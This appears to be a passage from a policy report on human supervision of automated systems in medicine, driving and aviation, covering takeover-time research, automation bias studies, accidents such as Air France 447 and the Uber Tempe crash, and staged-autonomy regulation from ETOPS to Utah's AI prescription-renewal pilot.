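American medical law makes a person's ability to check a recommendation part of the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
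2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance published in January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It treats time-critical decisions under the condition about independent review, whereas the 2022 version treated them under the condition about supporting a professional. An urgent alert is likely to fail under either version, but the new reason is clearer because an explanation doesn't help a clinician who has no time to read it.

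A cholesterol adviser and a sepsis alert both use ordinary patient records. The adviser compares a patient's age and blood results with a published guideline, lists the suitable drugs, and shows the doctor the figures and guideline passage it used. The alert searches hospital records for early signs of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill within hours, and prompts a doctor to act at once.

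| Condition | Cholesterol adviser | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met: it uses individual test results | Met, if it uses only individual results and notes |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional | Met | Met |
| Independent review | Met: the doctor can read the guideline, and a day's delay does little harm | Not met: the doctor has to act before reviewing the basis |
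| Result | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

The maker of the sepsis alert could not win an exemption by adding a longer explanation, because the doctor would still lack the time to use it. The tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans does not qualify either, because it analyses an image. The FDA regulates it even if the radiologist has plenty of time to look at the scan. The first condition therefore excludes from the exemption some software that a clinician could check quite well. This is partly reasonable, because a program can show which guideline it followed far more easily than it can show why it marked a pattern of pixels as possible bleeding.

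None of the four conditions concerns severity. A program that recommends chemotherapy could in principle be exempt if an oncologist has the time and information to review its advice, even though a wrong dose could kill the patient. Congress did let the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation if the agency finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Without such a finding, the FDA does not review the software before it goes on sale. European law has no equivalent exemption. Under Rule 11, the cholesterol adviser would be at least Class IIa and would therefore need outside certification.

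The independent-review condition also concerns what the maker intends and what the software allows. It does not require evidence that doctors read the guideline. The cholesterol adviser's legal status therefore stays the same even if a busy doctor accepts every suggestion, though that doctor is no longer much of a safeguard.

### Ten seconds on the motorway

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to take over. During that time the car must keep driving, show a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and switch off any film on its own screens. Within four seconds it must make the warning more insistent and add vibration if there was none. If the person still hasn't responded ten seconds after the first warning, the car may begin an automatic stop, called a *minimum risk manoeuvre*.

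The 361 metres that a car covers in those ten seconds at 130 km/h do not include the stop itself. The regulation says that the car should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and at that rate it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres:

361 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

This distance affects how early a rule requires the car to warn the person about an event known in advance, such as the exit where its route leaves the motorway. The warning must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car would have to give it at least 524 metres before the exit.

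The ten seconds are not evidence that people can take over in that time. In most situations, the regulation does not count the person as a safeguard, because the car has to remain safe if they do nothing. The car must also brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The exception is a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of power or a brake fault. The car may then start stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, so the person could be the last safeguard, with much less than ten seconds to help.

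The car also has to monitor whether the person is available. If it has not detected at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, it warns the person, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a request to take over. If the person fell asleep immediately after giving the last sign, and the maker used the longest intervals allowed, the car could drive for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about two kilometres, before beginning to stop. That would be reckless at Level 2, and it is tolerable at Level 3 only if the car can do all the driving in the meantime.

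These signs show that a person is awake, but not that they know a lorry is coming up in the next lane. The regulation therefore has a stricter check at handover. If the person responds to the request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it switches the system off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or in the mirrors. The person can still override the system by turning the wheel firmly enough.

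Motorway Pilot's ten-second handover would fit these rules, but its maker would have other requirements to meet. Above 60 km/h, the regulation requires the car to be able to change lanes during an automatic stop, so that it can reach a hard shoulder where there is one. On a bridge without a shoulder, it may stop in its own lane. The maker would also have to consider the film the person is watching, because the car can switch off its own screen but not the person's phone.

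*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a UN forum adopted wider rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The international motoring federation FIA responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise. The time-available test supports both points. A person who is free to look away has no reliable way to notice a silent failure, so it makes little sense to blame them for missing one.

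### What pilots may be assumed to do

Aviation rules quantify a few pilot responses. During take-off, for instance, the crew should no longer try to stop on the runway above a decision speed called V1. American certification rules require manufacturers to include in the calculated stopping distance the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1. At 150 knots, that adds about 154 metres.

When two aircraft get too close, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers similarly assume that a pilot will begin to respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the system later changes its instruction. These short times are reasonable because the pilot doesn't have to diagnose anything. The alert names the manoeuvre, and pilots rehearse it in simulators.

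Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed its crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit another aircraft, whose crew was descending on the instructions of its own TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Because of the accident, international rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when the two conflict, so a crew no longer has to spend the few seconds it has choosing which instruction to follow.

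Certification rules also limit what designers may expect of pilots. An aircraft must be controllable without exceptional skill, alertness or strength, so a safety case can't depend on actions that only a test pilot could perform. The rules grade alerts by how soon the crew must respond. A warning requires an immediate response, while a caution requires immediate awareness but lets the crew respond later.

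The two-second and five-second figures apply to one familiar event with one trained response. Regulators have no comparable figure for a crew facing several unfamiliar alerts at once. For those situations, engineers still rely on the FAA's general assumption about how crews respond, much as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

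## What trials and accidents show about human supervision

Engineers who count a human action as a safeguard are predicting what an ordinary person will do, perhaps years after the system enters service. Researchers have checked such predictions in simulators, clinics and crash records, and people have often done worse than designers assumed. But a carefully arranged form of human review did well in one very large trial of breast screening in Sweden.

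### Bainbridge's ironies and Air France 447

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the usual explanation for poor human supervision. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it can't handle a situation. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who hasn't been running the process must first work out what state it is in.

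Better automation makes the problem worse. An operator whose machine fails once every ten years is less alert and less practised than one who handles failures every day, and the rare failure is likely to be a strange one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents, and add that people who learn a job using agents may never acquire the skills to check them.

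Air France flight 447 is the standard example. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without automatic stall protection. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the co-pilots did not recognise the stall, nor did the captain when he returned from his rest break. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

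French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. The autopilot normally flew the aircraft at that height, so they had had little chance to learn on the job. The stall warning also misled them. The aircraft's computers rejected airspeeds below 60 knots as invalid and silenced the warning, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

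A single accident can't show how common such failures are. The investigators also looked at more than a dozen other flights that had lost airspeed readings while cruising, and those crews kept control. An engineer who had studied only those flights might have felt fairly confident relying on crews to respond correctly, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### How quickly drivers take over

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does something else while the car drives. Researchers measure the time from a warning or hazard until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average time was 0.87 seconds in one experiment, where people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another, where they responded to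 a 60-second countdown.

People took over faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were also faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment. Real drivers rarely have that advantage, since their first emergency may come after months of uneventful driving.

The average takeover time and its spread rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also produce more very slow drivers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, warned that averages hide the slowest drivers, who matter most because collisions come from that end of the distribution. They also pointed out that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove.

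Earlier reviews had suggested that seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take control and that ten is about enough. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent requests to take control, such as for a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system. The median time was about six seconds when reading and about four and a half when watching, and times varied more when reading. Across all drivers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels more than 900 metres in the longest of these. Some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry, which a short experiment without danger can't rule out.

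Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, but Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off, so these drivers were evidently paying attention.

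However, the danger often grew after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the car was closest to a collision about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average, so a safety analysis needs to continue after the driver takes over. Every clip contains a takeover, so the recordings can't show how often a driver should have taken over and didn't. Many also came from volunteers who use an open-source driving system, and such enthusiasts may watch it more closely than most people would.

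### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene if the automated system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

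The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering. It had also programmed its system to wait one second before braking in an emergency, to reduce the harm from false alarms. That left the operator as the only safeguard in the most urgent cases. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator,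 but managers seldom checked the footage.

Uber's operator was paid to supervise the car and had a clear duty to watch the road, but this did not solve Bainbridge's problem because she had almost nothing to do while she watched. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Tesla Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so drivers have to watch the road the whole time they use it. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside about half, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

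NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes in which investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

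At the time, Autopilot checked drivers' attention mainly by detecting a hand on the wheel. In an earlier review of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, NHTSA had detailed data on eleven crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, which satisfied the car's test, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

NHTSA's investigation can't show how often drivers failed, because the agency examined crashes and not the many times a driver corrected the car. Tesla also did not receive data from every crash, so NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate. The agency relied instead on the pattern among the crashes, which is good evidence that the attention checks were inadequate but weak evidence about whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

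In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, and updated their software. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autopilot away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autopilot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*.

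NHTSA soon doubted that the recall remedy was enough and opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), in April 2024 after 20 crashes involving updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, in NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered, the update did not change how warnings to the driver began. The tests are more informative than the crashes, because 20 crashes among two million cars mean little without a rate to compare them with.

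By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8 per cent of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether their drivers are now attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the remedy by early October 2026.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must also supervise. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognise glare and other conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. A driver who relied on that alert would have had almost no time to respond.

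### Wrong suggestions and fading skills in medicine

A radiologist who reviews an AI suggestion usually has more time than a driver, but may still accept a wrong one. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but they had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

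| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it is called *automation bias*. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in practice, because a real product should be wrong much less often, no patient's health depended on the answers in the experiment, and only five of the radiologists were very experienced. The result still counts against the assumption that a qualified reviewer will catch most errors.

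Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for a slower effect in a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. Doctors there had begun using AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

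Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, and the study has become the most-cited evidence for it. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might also have lowered the rate. Even with AI, the rate in the later period was only 25.3 per cent, lower than the unaided rate in the earlier period. Randomised trials of similar tools have generally found that they raise detection while in use, so this suggests that something besides skill had changed. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* counts colonoscopy and breast screening among the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI.

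Doctors who use language models have a harder checking task, because they must judge an argument and not just a mark on an image. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median diagnostic scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and so well above the doctors who used it. Those doctors therefore had access to better answers and often failed to use them.

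Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied the opposite error in a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. One group saw correct ChatGPT recommendations for six written cases, while the other saw deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, although every participant had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its output. Both trials were small and used written cases, and today's models are much stronger. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but if Bainbridge is right, their users may also become less ready to notice them.

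### The Swedish mammography trial

Screening programmes in Sweden normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a software-supported one. In the software-supported group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

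The trial reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The saving comes from giving most examinations one reader instead of two. If a tenth get two readers and the rest get one, the average falls from 2 readings per examination to 1.1, a saving of 45 per cent.

Radiologists also found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, so finding more does not necessarily help patients. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results.

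| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the trial's results were statistically consistent with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they narrowly succeeded. The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, but about two-thirds of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at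 screening, so its value depends on how many of those needed treatment. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper argues that most did, since they were mainly small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this.

Even on a cautious interpretation, the trial cut the readers' work by nearly half with no sign of lower quality. The task was narrow. Each reader looked at one kind of image and decided whether to call the woman back, and didn't have to decide within seconds. A person still read every examination. The researchers could also measure failure, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually and Swedish records capture it. Many organisations that rely on human review never learn which errors their reviewers missed.

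The Swedish rule also assigned second readers to the right mammograms. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, applied the software version used in MASAI to past mammograms. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, so two people would have read those mammograms under the Swedish rule. A newer version gave that score to 93.5 per cent, which is encouraging, but the product now on sale may no longer be the one tested in the trial.

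MASAI included no deliberately wrong scores like those Dratsch's team planted, so it did not test whether radiologists could catch the software's mistakes. A cancer with a score of 3 gets a single reader, who may relax on seeing the low score and miss the cancer. The trial shows that such misses did not outweigh the benefits overall when experienced Swedish radiologists used software that was usually right, but not whether those radiologists will read as well without it in ten years.

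### Monitoring, training and design

Carmakers often respond to drivers' poor results by proposing better attention monitoring. NHTSA partly agrees, since it concluded that Autopilot combined unusually weak attention checks with unusually permissive automation. A camera that tracks the eyes should catch inattentive drivers whom a steering-wheel sensor would miss. However, in a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot in a month and received nearly 3,900 attention warnings. The drivers learned to silence the warnings within a few seconds, usually by nudging the wheel.

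Drivers supervising an automated car may fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had volunteers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drove straight into the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either. Monitoring is therefore useful for checking that a driver is looking, but it cannot establish that the driver will act.

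The evidence for training is stronger where people can practise the skill itself. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Hand-flying practice alone would miss part of the problem. After Air France 447, regulators required airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. This is sensible, but such accidents are so rare that its effect is hard to measure. General instruction about AI looks less promising, given how the doctors in Qazi's study performed after their 20-hour course.

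Design changes can make people think before they see the machine's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary AI recommendations with versions that made users decide first, wait, or ask for the recommendation. Users accepted fewer wrong recommendations this way, but they also liked these versions less, so a company may be tempted to remove such features. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not bias their first readings. Examinations that the AI scored above a set threshold then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

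Another option is to have software do the continuous monitoring. In 15 clinics in Nairobi, a language model checked doctors' and clinical officers' decisions and interrupted them only when it found a possible problem. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without this tool, and reviewers found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped to run the study. The clinicians still made every decision themselves, so they kept practising the skills they would need if the software failed.

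## Widening autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

The fifth step of the procedure is to release a function in stages, and the sixth is to restrict or withdraw it when it does harm. Simulators and trials can only predict how a function will perform in service, so a regulator can also allow a small amount of real use, study the results, and then allow more.

| Scheme | Entry condition | What the holder gains | Who decides | What reverses it |
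|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Few engine shutdowns, and usually a year's experience | Routes farther from an airport | FAA | An unsafe engine, or a systemic fault at the airline |
| Driverless cars in California | Company certifies its tests and safety arrangements | Tests without a driver, then public use | State motor vehicle department | Unreasonable risk, or misleading information |
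| Changes to medical software | A plan that the FDA has reviewed | Updates without a new submission | FDA | An update that fails the plan's tests or falls outside it |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Doctors review the first renewals | Renewals without a doctor's prior review | Utah's Department of Commerce | The agreement is temporary |
| American reactors | No significant inspection findings | Routine inspection only | NRC | Findings that raise the risk of core damage |

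### Twin-engine airliners

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it has to land before that one fails too. From 1953, American regulators kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their one-engine cruising speed. As engines improved, the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its 2007 rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*. That rule allowed still longer routes.

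The FAA approves each combination of aircraft and engine, and then each airline. To qualify on its service record, a combination normally needs 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. The main test is how often its engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. The limits in this table come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, and the triggers for an airline to investigate come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

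| Time from an airport | Highest worldwide shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience an airline normally needs | Airline's own rate that triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | An existing 180-minute approval | 0.02 |

A simple calculation shows why longer routes need more reliable engines. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance that one of two engines shuts down during an eight-hour flight is 16 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. If the aircraft then needs three hours to reach an airport, the chance that the other engine also shuts down is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying the two chances gives about one double failure in 50 million flights. At a rate of 0.05, a double failure would be about six times as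 likely, because each chance would be 2.5 times as high.

The multiplication assumes that the engines fail independently. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines could disable the whole aircraft, so the FAA tells airlines to avoid doing the same work on both during the same maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they have to use separate mechanics or extra supervision, and check the work before the aircraft flies far from an airport.

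Some aircraft and airlines do not have to work through the stages. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a route to approval without prior service experience. The manufacturer has to run long engine tests, fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine, and show that it has removed the faults of earlier designs. Airlines can also substitute other experience or simulated operations, and by 2008 the FAA was granting most approvals through an accelerated process. Evidence gathered before approval can therefore replace some of the time in service, but the FAA still monitors the engines afterwards.

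An airline has to report an engine shutdown within 96 hours. If its shutdown rate passes the trigger, it has 30 days to report whether the shutdowns have a common cause or point to a systemic error. The FAA will not withdraw permission because of the rate alone, since one event can distort the record of a small airline. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01. But if the airline's own practices are at fault, the FAA can shorten its permitted distance or revoke the approval.

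Good results can also reduce how often manufacturers report. Under a regulation reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for repair stations, manufacturers report on reliability every month, but the FAA may accept quarterly reports once the shutdown rate has stayed within its limits for long enough.

By 2007 shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, half the lowest rate the FAA had once thought achievable. The FAA gives ETOPS much of the credit. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to fix small faults because a poor record could close an ocean route.

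### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company that wanted to test without a driver had to certify that its cars could drive themselves within a stated operational design domain. It also needed a communication link to each car and a plan to help police and firefighters deal with the cars. For deployment, it had to certify that it had tested the cars in the intended conditions and judged them safe. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, controlled paid passenger service. Neither agency set a maximum crash rate comparable to the engine shutdown rate.

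Cruise, which General Motors controlled, reached the last stage in August 2023, when the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, as Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023) reported. Pulling over is a normal fallback for reaching a minimal risk condition, but here it added to the harm because the software did not recognise what had happened.

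The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately and with no set end date (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). The two main reasons it gave were that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information (quoted in Motor Authority's *Cruise parks robotaxis in California after DMV pulls permit*). The DMV said Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the car pulled over, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

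Cruise could still test with a safety driver, and the DMV told it what it would have to do to get its permits back. The company soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false report. It had resumed some driving with people behind the wheel by that December, when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

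The new UN regulation also relies on a broad safety argument instead of one number. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system. The rules also include monitoring after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the January draft of a related technical regulation set no single performance threshold.

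Avoiding a single threshold makes sense for a vehicle that might carry parcels in one city and passengers in another, but it leaves more to each authority's judgement. Such regulations usually take effect about six months after governments receive formal notice, so this one will probably apply from early 2027 in countries that adopt it.

### Medical software that changes after approval

A maker of medical software may need a new FDA submission when it makes a significant change. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can describe future changes and have the FDA review them along with the product. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing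 them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose the maker of the tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans expects to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its plan might require every new version to find at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a set of unseen scans, including some from the new scanner, without raising more false alarms than the current version. If a version passed, the maker could release it to hospitals without another FDA submission. Extending the tool to skull fractures would normally require a new submission, because the plan covers only bleeds. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

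The plan gives the maker more freedom to change the tool but gives the tool no more autonomy. A radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a decision clinicians normally make. The pilot covers 192 drugs, which treat chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs, and changes to treatment. The agent asks patients about their symptoms, medical history and other drugs they take, and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

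Published accounts differ on how much work doctors must review first. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a 12-month pilot in three phases:

1. A doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy.
2. Doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. The third phase follows after those 1,250 patients.

Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Medical Economics (2026) describes this as Doctronic's own requirement, so the company may have set a stricter rule than the state's.

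The difference matters because 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs is only about 1.3 patients per drug. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 independent renewals, they could conclude from the formula for failure-free tests only that the rate of serious errors was probably below 1.2 per cent. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would at least test the agent on every kind of drug.

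The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on the first five months of results, published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, a rate that would leave about 90 disputed in every 1,000. Some disputes may reflect a doctor's caution rather than a danger to the patient, so the doctors' reasons matter more than the percentage. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with the company, but the state has started an independent review.

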